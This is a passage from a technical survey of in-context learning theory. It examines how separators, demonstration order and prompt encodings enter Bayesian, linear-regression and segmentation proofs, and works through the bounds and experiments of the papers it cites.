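The weight on the wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations, provided that the divergence exceeds $8\log\frac{1}{c_1 c_2}$. As in the theorem of Xie and colleagues, each demonstration has to add more evidence than its delimiter removes.

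Lemma 1 holds even if the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped, because a flipped label changes a probability by at most another factor of $1/c_2$. Wies and colleagues connect this with the finding by Min and colleagues that random labels do little harm, but add that labels do matter when they are the main difference between two tasks, as with "foo" and "bar".

### How independent must the text be?

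The main result, Theorem 2, also requires a margin. For every input, the probability of the best label must exceed that of any other label by at least $4(1 - c_1^2)$. A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so

$$4(1 - c_1^2) \le 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c_1 \ge \sqrt{3/4} \approx 0.866$$

The text before a newline may therefore raise the probability of what follows by at most about 15%, or lower it by about 13%. Even within these limits, a newline with $c_1 = 0.9$ requires a margin of at least 0.76 on every input, which excludes any film review whose label people might disagree about.

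Wies and colleagues argue that two consecutive paragraphs aren't highly dependent. That is reasonable for most pairs of paragraphs, but the assumption covers all pairs of strings. If one line of a list begins with "7.", the next is more likely to begin with "8." than a line chosen without that context, by far more than 15%. Similarly, an unusual name in one paragraph makes the same name much more likely in the next. A concept could account for some of this dependence, for example if each film had its own concept, but then there would be many more concepts to tell apart.

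A lemma in the published version's appendix requires only that the margin exceed $1 - c_1^2$. Under this condition, any positive $c_1$ is possible if the labels are clear enough. For a margin of 0.4, $c_1$ would have to exceed 0.775. Theorem 2 still states the stricter condition, which requires $c_1$ to be at least 0.949 for the same margin.

### How the vocabulary enters

The probabilities of all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary add up to 1, and each is above the lower limit $c_2$, so $c_2$ must be below $1/V$. The divergence the theory requires therefore grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

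The paper gives two different thresholds for the divergence. Lemma 1 requires more than $8\log\frac{1}{c_1 c_2}$, while Theorem 2 requires only more than $\log\frac{1}{c_1 c_2}$. The proof of Theorem 2 relies on Lemma 1, so the two should match, but they differ in both the preprint and the published version. The table gives the smallest possible thresholds in nats for $c_1 = 0.9$.

| Vocabulary size | Threshold in Theorem 2 | Threshold in Lemma 1 |
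|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 37.7 |
| 50,000 | 10.9 | 87.4 |
| 200,000 | 12.3 | 98.5 |

The first row could describe a model that reads single characters, which is how the paper introduces its alphabet. The other two rows use vocabulary sizes closer to those of current language models. For a demonstration of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the threshold in Lemma 1 is 4.4 nats per token, so each token would have to be, on average, about 79 times as probable under the right concept as under a wrong one. The threshold in Theorem 2 lowers that factor to 1.7.

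The larger threshold also excludes short demonstrations. Since no token has a probability below $c_2$, a demonstration of $T$ tokens can provide at most $T\log\frac{1}{c_2}$ nats. This can exceed $8\log\frac{1}{c_1 c_2}$ only if $T$ is more than 8. The first demonstration in format B has seven tokens, counting the arrow and the label but not the newline, so Lemma 1 cannot apply to a prompt made of such demonstrations.

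The smaller threshold may be nearly right even though the paper doesn't prove it. If the labels are correct, the allowance for flipped labels is unnecessary. A newline can also only lower the probability of a prompt, so the factor of $1/c_2$ is needed for the right concept but not for the wrong one. With these two changes, the same argument shows that the wrong concepts fade whenever

$$\text{KL} > 2\log\frac{1}{c_1} + \log\frac{1}{c_2}$$

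For $c_1 = 0.9$ and a vocabulary of 50,000, the right side is at least 11.0, compared with 10.9 in Theorem 2. Most of that value comes from $c_2$, which allows for the newline being extremely improbable under the right concept. A newline that often follows a label would add much less, so a bound that used its actual probability could be far better.

The required number of demonstrations is also high. By the formula in the proof of Lemma 1, 95% confidence would take about 225 demonstrations if each had 20 tokens, with a divergence of 100 nats and a vocabulary of 50,000. GPT-3's prompts usually had 10 to 100. Such bounds are often loose, and this one mainly shows that the required number doesn't grow extremely fast as demonstrations get longer or more accuracy is needed.

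### Which separators satisfy the assumptions?

The assumptions suit a newline better than most separators. The table shows what each one contributes to the proofs and where it fails.

| Assumption | What it gives the proof | Why a newline roughly fits | Separators that break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only delimiter states emit the delimiter (Xie) | Known boundaries between demonstrations | In a list of short items, it ends the item | A space or comma, or a newline when inputs have several lines |
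| The delimiter favours no wrong concept strongly (Xie) | A limited cost per demonstration | It occurs in nearly all kinds of text | A marker typical of another kind of document, such as code |
| Demonstrations start like text after a delimiter (Xie) | The right concept gives the right answer | A new line often starts a new item | A space, which usually continues a sentence |
| Strings on either side are nearly independent (Wies) | A product over demonstrations | Paragraphs often stand alone | Numbered tags, since each number predicts the next |
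| Every token is always possible (Wies) | No concept drops out because of one odd token | It can follow almost any text | Special tokens that occur only in fixed places |

The space violates several of these assumptions, and it also performed badly in the tests by Su and colleagues. The assumptions predict performance poorly for other separators. An exclamation mark can occur inside an input and is less neutral than a newline, but Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on MMLU with the exclamation mark.

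XML-style tags could help or hurt. A closing tag marks the boundary more reliably than a newline does, as Assumption 1 requires. But tags are much more common in web pages and code than in ordinary prose, so they could favour a wrong concept. Chat models may have seen many tagged demonstrations in training, which would make tags typical of the right concept instead. The constants depend on the model's training data as well as on the separator, and a user normally can't inspect that data.

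### Does the order of the evidence matter?

Both proofs replace the probability of a prompt with a product over its demonstrations, and a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. Apart from the error terms, the proofs therefore treat the demonstrations as exchangeable, meaning that every order has the same probability. By a theorem of de Finetti, an infinite sequence is exchangeable exactly when it is a mixture of independent draws, that is, when the items are independent given some hidden concept.

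The order effects in few-shot prompts already show that real models aren't exactly exchangeable. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property:

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

Suppose a model has seen 50 coin flips and gives heads a probability of 0.3 for the next one. If it then generates 100 more flips itself, its probability of heads will rise in some sequences and fall in others, but the average across sequences must stay at 0.3 because the model has received no new data.

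They gave models up to 100 observations, had them generate more, and compared the results with those of an ordinary Bayesian model. The data were coin flips, draws from a bell curve, or records of patients with an invented disease. The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

With coin flips, most models passed when they generated half as many flips as they had seen, although GPT-4 failed in two of three settings. When they generated twice as many, they failed more often. With ten times as many, the two open models drifted further, producing more and more ones. In the main bell-curve test, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient records. Fine-tuning a small GPT-3 on similar data helped, but the model still didn't always pass.

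The test by Falck and colleagues rules out Bayesian models that treat the data as exchangeable, which is a narrower result than their conclusion that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. A model trained on ordinary text could reasonably treat order as informative, even though the prompt described the data as independent draws. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that Xie and colleagues' theory doesn't strictly assume exchangeability, but point out that its other assumptions make it behave much like a theory that does. So the test is stronger evidence against the approximation in Xie and colleagues' proof than against the general idea that models infer a concept.

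The test's main results also don't show how much of the drift depends on separators. Falck and colleagues put punctuation such as semicolons or commas between the values, but don't report a comparison of different separators. They tried a format from earlier work that puts spaces between the digits of a number, and rejected it partly because GPT-2 often responded to it with unrelated text.

*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) accepts that language models violate exchangeability and shuffles the demonstrations at inference time, which requires extra computation but no fine-tuning. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) still assumes exchangeability within a task, but as a property of the data rather than the network.

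Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that exact exchangeability fails and ask how much this costs. Let $b$ be the ideal Bayesian prediction, $q^g$ the model's prediction when the demonstrations are in order $g$, and $\bar{q}$ the average of its predictions over all orders. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\, \text{KL}(b \,\|\, q^g) = \text{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar{q}) + J, \qquad J \ge 0$$

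The left side is the average error with a single order. It equals the error of the averaged prediction plus $J$, the extra error from using one order instead of averaging over orders. $J$ is zero only if order has no effect on the prediction.

Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were tested on random sequences of digits. After 256 digits, their predictions were within 0.020 and 0.011 bits of the Bayesian ones, respectively, for sequences containing two different digits, and within 0.039 and 0.022 bits for sequences containing four. Before scoring, 1% of a uniform distribution was mixed in to prevent extreme errors. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies, especially after only a few digits.

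Predictions can still depend on order when the average error is this small. Chlon and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between the predictions for two random orders is at most twice the error in nats. An error of 0.020 bits therefore allows a typical difference of up to 17 percentage points in the probability of a digit, which is enough to change the answer when two options are close.

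The identity also holds when $g$ ranges over separators or whole templates that carry the same information, rather than over orders. $J$ then measures how much worse the model does with one chosen format than with its predictions averaged over many. Unlike the constants in the theorems about delimiters, $J$ could be measured directly on tasks where the ideal prediction is known.

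## Why do the regression theories contain no separators at all?

The regression theories contain no separators because their prompts are lists of numerical vectors, not text. Researchers decide in advance which vector holds an input and which holds its label, so the network never has to find the end of a demonstration. This setup makes exact theorems possible, but those theorems predict nothing about separators.

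### A prompt made of numbers

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, started this line of work. They introduce in-context learning with a translation prompt in which arrows join French words to English ones and commas separate the pairs. Their formal definition leaves out the arrows and commas:

$$(x_1, f(x_1), \dots, x_k, f(x_k), x_{\text{query}})$$

In their main experiment, each input $x_i$ is a list of 20 numbers drawn from a bell curve, and its label is a weighted sum of those numbers, $y_i = w \cdot x_i$. Each prompt has new weights $w$, which the network has to work out from the demonstrations. Twenty demonstrations give 20 equations for the 20 unknown weights, so least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data, finds them exactly.

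Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters from scratch on 32 million of these prompts and no text. They divided its squared error by 20, so that always answering zero would score 1. The error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40. The network must have learned a general way of fitting the weights rather than memorising them, because even the best match among the 32 million sets of weights from training would give an error of about 0.2.

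### Concat and interleave

A transformer receives its prompt as a matrix with one column per token. Since a label is one number and an input is several, researchers have to choose how to fit both into columns of the same height. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, write out the two common choices, which they call concat and interleave. Take two demonstrations, $(1, 0)$ with label 3 and $(0, 1)$ with label 2, and the query $(1, 1)$:

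$$\text{concat: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 3 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{interleave: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 & 0 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The hidden weights are 3 and 2, so the right answer is 5. The zero at the bottom of the last column marks the place of the missing label.

Concat puts each input and its label in the same column, so the encoding already pairs them and marks where each demonstration ends. Interleave puts them in separate columns and fills the unused rows with zeros. The network then has to connect each label with the input before it, but this is still fairly easy because inputs and labels occupy different rows and every demonstration takes exactly two columns. Neither matrix has a column for an arrow or a newline. Garg and colleagues used interleave, while many of the later theorems assume concat.

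### How one layer takes a gradient step

Concat makes the proofs easy because a single attention layer can multiply an input by its label if both are in the same column. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) uses this to build a layer that performs gradient descent, a method that improves a set of weights in steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For $N$ demonstrations, the error to reduce is

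$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

Starting from $w = 0$, one step of size $\eta$ gives the weights $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for the query is then

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

Linear attention is attention without the exponentials and the division that normally make the attention weights add up to 1. It adds $\sum_j (k_j \cdot q)\, v_j$ to the last column, where $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of column $j$ and $q$ is the query of the last column. This sum equals the one in the gradient step if $k_j$ is the input part of column $j$, $q$ is the input part of the last column, and $v_j$ is the label part of column $j$ times $\eta/N$. One layer of linear attention then does exactly what one gradient step does.

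In the example, $\sum_i y_i x_i = 3 \cdot (1,0) + 2 \cdot (0,1) = (3, 2)$. With $\eta = N = 2$, the prediction is $3 + 2 = 5$, which is correct. The inputs were chosen so that a single step gives the exact answer, and with random inputs it gives only an approximate one.

The construction requires each key and its value to come from the same column. When inputs and labels are interleaved, every column has either a zero input or a zero label, so their product is always zero. The prediction of a single linear layer then depends on the labels only through the sum of their squares. That sum is 13 whether the hidden weights are $(3, 2)$ or $(-3, -2)$, but the correct prediction is 5 for the first and −5 for the second. Both sets of weights are equally likely, so the layer's best prediction is zero.

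Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single linear layer on concat prompts with ten demonstrations. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step, even for inputs outside the range used in training. After correcting for scale, they found that its weights matched the ones they had constructed by hand.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that training leads to such a solution. They study an idealised form of training, with unlimited prompts and infinitely small steps, and show that it reaches the best possible weights for one linear layer from a suitable starting point. If the inputs have $d$ independent entries with variance 1, the trained layer predicts

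$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{d+1}{N}}\; x_{\text{query}} \cdot \Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i\Bigr)$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations in each training prompt and $M$ the number in the test prompt. Their theorem also gives the exact error. For the task of Garg and colleagues, on the same scale, it is

$$\frac{\frac{d+1}{M} + \frac{(d+1)^2}{N^2}}{\bigl(1 + \frac{d+1}{N}\bigr)^2}$$

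With $d = 20$ and 40 demonstrations in each training and test prompt, the error is 0.34. Even with unlimited demonstrations in the training prompts, the layer would need 2,100 in the test prompt to reduce the error to 0.01. The formula for the prediction also implies that if all the inputs in a long test prompt, including the query, are twice as large as in training, the prediction is about four times too large.

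The 12-layer network of Garg and colleagues had an error of 0.0006 with 40 demonstrations, so it must do more than one gradient step. Anwar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing a few demonstrations to try to force a model to give an answer they chose. Changing one demonstration is enough for the one-layer linear model. In the small example, replacing the first label with 98 moves the prediction from 5 to 100. When they gave the altered prompts to deeper GPT-2-type transformers, the predictions got worse but did not move to the chosen answer. Prompts designed to mislead least squares didn't reliably mislead the deeper transformers in the same way either.

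Anwar and colleagues used concat for the linear model and interleave for the deeper ones. The models also differ in depth and type of attention, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference comes from the encoding. Zhang and colleagues note that training would proceed differently with another encoding.

### The same encodings in 2026

Recent papers still use these encodings. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, writes each demonstration as a row $[1, x, y]$ and calls this a natural form of input. The query is the last row, with $y$ set to 0. Hagiwara constructs a two-layer network that approximately computes the least-squares line, which requires the first layer to find the mean of the inputs.

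The query causes a problem here because attention adds its row to the sum like any other. If four inputs have a mean of 2 and the query is 10, the network computes $2 + 10/4 = 4.5$. Hagiwara's first solution is to assume so many demonstrations that the query hardly affects the result. A later paper, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), uses a mask to hide the last row from the calculation. *Context Collapse* (2026) also uses a mask, to keep the other tokens from attending to the last one. The researchers have to tell these networks which item is the query, whereas a model given a text prompt has to work that out from the missing label at the end.

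Interleaving also remains common in experiments. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) follows the set-up of Garg and colleagues to study how abilities develop during training, and *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) turns $K$ pairs into $2K$ tokens.

### When the network has to do the pairing

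Von Oswald and colleagues also studied prompts that put inputs and labels in separate tokens. They proved that one attention layer can turn such a prompt into concat form, provided that each token also includes its position. They then trained a two-layer network on alternating tokens. The network matched one gradient step, whereas two layers could take two steps if inputs and labels were already paired. Training took about ten times as long, and its speed varied a lot between runs.

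Shortly before the network's error dropped, each token's vector after the first layer became highly sensitive to the next token and no other. Von Oswald and colleagues take this as evidence that the first layer copies each label next to its input and the second layer takes the gradient step. They could not train the network with linear attention in the first layer, so they used ordinary attention there.

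In *Theoretical Understanding of In-Context Learning in Shallow Transformers with Unstructured Data*, Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024) identified which parts of a transformer make this pairing possible. Their experiments used interleaved prompts with 30 demonstrations and inputs of five numbers. A network with one attention layer failed, and so did one with two layers but no causal mask. With two layers and the mask, the error fell quickly as the number of demonstrations grew. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the error with one layer stays roughly constant regardless of the number of demonstrations.

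The mask helps because it treats early and late tokens differently. In the construction Xing and colleagues analyse, the first layer gives each token the average of all tokens up to that point. The token for label $y_i$ then contains some of its own input $x_i$, mixed with all the earlier inputs. Without the mask, every token would receive the same average, which contains no information about which label belongs to which input.

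This crude way of pairing them gives a bound on the squared error that shrinks only in proportion to $d / \log D$, where $D$ is the number of demonstrations. To halve that bound, a prompt with 30 demonstrations would need 900. With proper pairing, they prove a bound proportional to $d / D$, so 60 would be enough. The trained network did better than the crude construction suggests, but adding a learned position encoding still reduced its mean squared error from 0.485 to 0.188. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.

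Xing and colleagues also tested a position encoding designed by hand, which gave 0.199, nearly as good as the learned one. It adds the same vector to both tokens of a demonstration, which marks them as a pair, and uses perpendicular vectors for different demonstrations. However, a $p$-dimensional space can hold at most $p$ mutually perpendicular vectors. Xing and colleagues prove that pairing fails when there are far more demonstrations than dimensions, and that a larger embedding (the vector that represents each token) solves this.

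Position encoding without the mask causes a different failure. The network learns during training to copy each answer from the token right after the input, so its training error is almost zero, but in a real test that token isn't there yet.

Xing and colleagues regard the paired form as preferable, but they also study the form with separate tokens because text doesn't come in pairs. Their prompts are still much more regular than text, since each input is always one token and so is each label. If each word and punctuation mark of the film reviews in format B is one token, the three labels are tokens 7, 15 and 22. The spacing between labels varies, so a position encoding that marks every second token as a label would not help.

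### Training on sequences closer to text

Unlike language models, the networks in all these experiments were trained on the same kind of prompt they were tested on. *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning* (Wibisono and Wang, 2024) therefore trained models on artificial sentences and tested them on prompts with a different structure. How much position mattered depended on the task.

Word order matters little for some word pairs. Researchers trained an older type of model, continuous bag of words, on sentences that mentioned countries together with their capitals. This model predicts a word from the other words in a sentence and ignores their order. After one demonstration of a country and its capital, it gave the right capital for a new country 81% of the time because it had learned which words occur together. With five demonstrations, accuracy fell to 65%.

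Position matters when the model has to continue a pattern with new tokens. In one experiment, the training sequences had the form *abacdc*, where each group of three ends by repeating its first token. The prompts used new combinations of tokens. Wibisono and Wang also added filler tokens to the training sequences but not to the prompts. The table shows the accuracy of one-layer models with 100-dimensional embeddings.

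| Position encoding | No filler | One filler token at a random place | Three filler tokens together, outside the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Sinusoidal (fixed wave patterns) | 96% | 0% | 55% |
| Rotary (based on relative distance) | 48% | 0% | 0% |

They prove that an ideal model would score zero with one random filler token and 100% with a block of three. In training, the single filler token could appear anywhere except at the very end of a sequence. If a prompt begins with *abacd* and no filler has appeared yet, the filler must come next under that rule, so an ideal model predicts a filler token. The model scores zero even though it has learned the rules of its training sequences perfectly, because the prompt follows different rules.

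The block of three is somewhat like an example separator because it leaves each group intact. Models with learned position encoding handled it well, but those with rotary encoding, which the Llama models use, did not. The models tested had only one layer and a vocabulary of 40 tokens, so the result doesn't mean that rotary encoding makes large models worse at handling separators.

A second failure is even more closely related to format. Suppose every training sentence consists of a country, four unrelated words, and then the country's capital. The prompt is "Japan Tokyo France Paris Italy". The model has been trained on all of these pairs, but it has also learned that the sixth word is the capital of the first. Wibisono and Wang prove that an ideal model would answer "Tokyo". In their experiments with this layout, accuracy was at most 1%, whether the model had one layer or five. Real text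 puts related words in many different positions, so a language model is unlikely to fail this completely. Still, the example shows that a model can have learned every pair in a prompt and give the wrong answer because the layout differs from its training text.

### What carries over to text prompts

Leaving out the separators has advantages. Garg and colleagues could rule out memorisation, which is hard to do with a language model, because they had generated all the training data. *Context Collapse* uses linear regression for a similar reason, to isolate the model's ability to learn and apply an algorithm. Hoogland and colleagues add that the best possible solution is known, so researchers can measure how close a network comes to it.

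The simplification also allows exact results that would be too hard to derive for text. For example, *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* derives the precise error of a linear attention model for large problems and finds a sharp transition that depends on task structure.

There is also some evidence that language models do something similar after they pair labels with inputs. In the circuit that Gao and Gao traced, one step adds each sentence's class to its label's vector, which resembles the copying that von Oswald and colleagues found. The later lookup resembles the weighted sum over labels in linear attention. So the regression theories may be a reasonable model of what happens after the pairing, but none of these experiments tested whether language models perform gradient descent on text.

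The theories can't explain why accuracy differs between formats, because they would represent formats A and B of the film-review task as the same matrix. The one-layer formula also gives the same answer for every order of the demonstrations, because it only adds them up. Its agreement with experiments on number pairs is therefore no evidence that order or separators should be harmless in text.

The numbers of layers and demonstrations also don't carry over to language models, because a language model needs part of its depth for segmentation and may get some of the pairs wrong. A simple calculation shows how much error such mistakes could add. Suppose the one-layer model matches a fraction $q$ of the labels with an input from another demonstration. The inputs are independent, so the wrong products $y_i x_j$ average out to zero, and the estimated weights shrink to $(1 - q)\,w$. As demonstrations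 are added, the error on the scale of Garg and colleagues then levels off at $q^2$ instead of zero, or about 0.04 if one label in five is mismatched. A separator that makes boundaries harder to find could raise $q$, but the regression theories can't be used to predict by how much, because the researchers have already matched the inputs and labels in the prompts.

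## What can be proved when the format is not taken for granted?

Researchers have proved that a transformer can identify which characters in a prompt are the separators, as long as the correct way of dividing the text is clearly more probable than the others. This proof assumes that the template isn't misleading. Another proof shows that a misleading template loses its influence as the number of demonstrations grows, as long as every demonstration uses the same one, but it assumes that the separators have already been identified.

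### Finding the separators by probability

*A Mechanism for Sample-Efficient In-Context Learning for Sparse Retrieval Tasks* (Abernethy, Marinov and colleagues, 2023) starts from the string that the model receives rather than from a list of pairs. The model must identify the label separator and the example separator from a set of candidate delimiters, such as the comma, colon, semicolon, tab and newline.

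Their example is a prompt of Shakespeare quotations, each followed by the name of the play. It begins:

```
Double, double toil and trouble: / Macbeth; To die, - To sleep, - To sleep! / Hamlet;
```

A slash separates each quotation from its play and a semicolon ends each demonstration, but the colon, comma and hyphen could also be separators. The table shows how the text is split using the correct pair of separators and using an incorrect pair.

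| Label and example separator | First input | First label | Second input | Second label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/` and `;` | Double, double toil and trouble: | Macbeth | To die, - To sleep, - To sleep! | Hamlet |
| `:` and `-` | Double, double toil and trouble | / Macbeth; To die, | To sleep, | none |

The correct pair gives pieces that could each stand alone as a text. The wrong pair gives odd ones, such as "/ Macbeth; To die,". Abernethy and colleagues turn this into a maximum-likelihood rule, which picks the pair that makes the pieces most probable:

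$$(\hat{s}_L, \hat{s}_E) = \arg\max_{s_L,\, s_E}\; p_0(x_*) \prod_{i=1}^{k} p_0(x_i)\, p_0(y_i)$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability that the pretraining distribution assigns to a piece as a separate text, and $x_*$ is the query. Both the pieces and the number of demonstrations $k$ depend on the pair. If a demonstration contains no label separator, the rule treats all of it as input. If it contains two, the pair gets a very low probability.

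The formula leaves out the probability of the separators, so an unusual separator is not penalized. It even helps, because a wrong pair leaves the unusual character inside one of the pieces and makes that piece improbable. In the Bayesian theories, by contrast, a delimiter that is improbable under the right concept makes learning harder.

The separators must be single tokens from the candidate list and must never occur inside an input or a label. These conditions exclude the space, which also separates the words of each question and which did badly in the tests by Su and colleagues. They also exclude the newline when reviews run to several paragraphs, and the label separator of format A, which contains the field name "Sentiment".

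The formula can also go wrong on familiar tasks, because it ignores the connection between an input and its label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Hamlet" has a probability of 1 in 100,000 as a separate text. After the second quotation, a slash has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and "Hamlet" then follows the slash with a probability of 1 in 2. Leaving the slash and the play's name inside the input is then 50 times as probable as splitting there. A model could avoid this mistake by using the fact that the prompt always ends with the label separator. The formula evidently doesn't use this clue, because the wrong pair in the Shakespeare example doesn't fit it.

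### One attention head for each pair

Abernethy and colleagues prove that a transformer can apply this rule with a fixed number of layers. Their construction gives every candidate pair its own attention head in each layer, which works as follows:

1. In the first layer, each token finds the most recent example separator before it.
2. In the second, it finds the most recent label separator.
3. The third checks that no demonstration contains two label separators.
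4. The fourth computes the log-probability of each token given only the earlier tokens in the same piece.

The network then adds up the log-probabilities for each pair and picks the pair with the highest total.

For the fourth step, Abernethy and colleagues assume that pretraining supplies a module that can compute these probabilities while ignoring everything before the piece begins. They argue this is reasonable because language models learn to predict the next token, but a language model normally uses all the earlier text to do that. The construction also needs many heads, since ten candidates form 90 ordered pairs and the 30 characters that Su and colleagues tested would form 870.

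The theorem proves that such a transformer exists, not that training produces one. Their main experiment tests the next stage of the theory, in which the model has to find a rule that fits all the demonstrations, and doesn't look for these heads. They trained an eight-layer network on lists of five numbers, where the label was always the number at one fixed position. Its error dropped to zero about as soon as the demonstrations showed which position to copy. Every demonstration took six tokens and there were no separators, so the network didn't have to work out where the boundaries were.

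### At least 85 demonstrations

The number of demonstrations needed depends on how far the correct pair is ahead of the others. Let $u_i$ be one demonstration, $\sigma^*$ the correct pair and $\sigma'$ a wrong one. Abernethy and colleagues assume that, whatever came earlier in the prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_{\sigma^*}(u_i \mid \text{earlier text})}{p_{\sigma'}(u_i \mid \text{earlier text})}\right] \ge c > 0$$

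for every wrong pair. They also assume that no pair gives a demonstration a probability below $\nu$. The rule then finds the correct pair with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ if the number of demonstrations satisfies

$$n \ge \frac{16\,\bigl(\log\frac{1}{\nu}\bigr)^2 \log\frac{|V|}{\delta}}{c^2}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of candidate delimiters. To prove this, they add up the log-ratios over the demonstrations and use Azuma's inequality, which limits how far such a sum is likely to fall below its expected value. They then allow for the chance that any of the wrong pairs might win.

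The bound has a minimum that no separator can beat. A probability is at most 1, so the numerator of the ratio is at most 1, and its denominator is at least $\nu$. The log-ratio therefore never exceeds $\log\frac{1}{\nu}$, and neither can its average:

$$c \le \log\frac{1}{\nu} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge 16 \log\frac{|V|}{\delta}$$

With ten candidates and 95% confidence, this is $16 \log 200 = 84.8$, so the theorem never guarantees success with fewer than 85 demonstrations. The bound is much higher for a less favourable separator. If $\log\frac{1}{\nu}$ is 50 nats and $c$ is 10, the bound is 2,120 demonstrations, even though the correct pair makes each demonstration about 22,000 times as probable in a typical case.

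The minimum of 85 comes from the method of proof, not from segmentation itself. If $c$ equals its upper limit, every demonstration must favour the correct pair by the maximum amount, so one would be enough. The last line of the proof, before simplification, would already lower the minimum to 61. Using the version of the inequality that takes in the full range of the log-ratio, from $-\log\frac{1}{\nu}$ to $\log\frac{1}{\nu}$, reduces it to 16.

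The formula does predict how separators differ. Halving $c$ quadruples the required number of demonstrations, while increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 100 raises the minimum only from 85 to 122. Abernethy and colleagues don't estimate $c$ for any real separator, though anyone with an open model could do so by computing the probabilities of the pieces.

They tested separators on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. In four tasks, the model had to give facts such as the year a scientist died. They separated demonstrations with a newline, a slash or the word "but", and inputs from labels with a colon, an arrow, "is" or "is not". They ran each task ten times with different demonstrations and accepted an answer if it appeared within the first three tokens of the reply. They report that performance was sensitive to the choice of separator, but give the accuracies only in a chart.

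This test can't show that poor segmentation caused the differences, because some of the separators have meanings. With the separator "is not", for example, a demonstration becomes "Houston Astros is not 2017", which contradicts the answer it is meant to teach. The segmentation formula doesn't account for a separator's meaning, so it doesn't predict that "is not" will do worse than "is".

### A template as evidence about the task

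Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, study how a template can point to the wrong task. In this paper, from March 2026, they treat the template as an instruction $i$ that is more or less probable under each task, as in the Bayesian theories. For a prompt $z$ with $N$ demonstrations, the odds of a wrong task $t$ against the right task $t^*$ are

$$\frac{p(t \mid z)}{p(t^* \mid z)} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi(t)\; p(i \mid t)\; p(x_{\text{query}} \mid t)}{\pi(t^*)\; p(i \mid t^*)\; p(x_{\text{query}} \mid t^*)}}_{\text{does not change with } N} \;\cdot\; \prod_{n=1}^{N} R_n$$

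where $\pi$ is the prior and $R_n$ is the probability of demonstration $n$ under the wrong task divided by its probability under the right one. The instruction appears only in the first part. If the tasks produce different kinds of demonstrations, the product shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows and eventually outweighs any fixed first part. With high probability, the ideal predictor's output then satisfies

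$$\bigl|\,p(y \mid z) - p(y \mid x_{\text{query}}, t^*)\,\bigr| \le \beta e^{-\alpha N}$$

once $N$ is large enough. The rate $\alpha$ depends on how well the demonstrations distinguish the right task from its closest competitor, and $\beta$ includes the effects of the prior and the template. For any two templates, the predictions differ by at most $2\beta e^{-\alpha N}$.

The result covers a wrong instruction that stays the same, such as a minus sign in every demonstration of an addition task. It doesn't cover wrong instructions that change from one demonstration to the next, such as a minus sign, then "product", then "mod". For these, Tong and colleagues present a theorem titled "Failure of Convergence", which gives only an upper bound on the error. The bound doesn't shrink to zero, but the error still could, so the theorem doesn't prove that convergence fails. As $N$ grows, the bound rises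 above 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities, and then gives no information about the error.

For small deviations from the correct instruction, the template's contribution grows no faster than $e^{b\sqrt{N}}$ for some constant $b$. The evidence multiplies it by $e^{-\alpha N}$, and the product tends to zero because $N$ grows faster than $\sqrt{N}$. Tong and colleagues say that this growth prevents them from concluding that the error vanishes, but the bound breaks down only when they extend it to larger deviations.

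### Seven prompt formats

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, October 2026) classifies instructions by whether they are supported rather than whether they are correct. An instruction is supported if pretraining ever paired it with the intended task. For example, an Indian English speaker may write "revert" to mean "reply". Even if the word is common in a model's training data, where it usually means "undo", it is unsupported if it never appeared there with the task of replying.

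| Format | Supported? | Placement | Example | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Once | "Classify ticket priority" | Fixed |
| 2 | No | Once | "revert" for "reply" | Fixed, if finite |
| 3 | Yes | Same in every demonstration | `task: sentiment` | Fixed |
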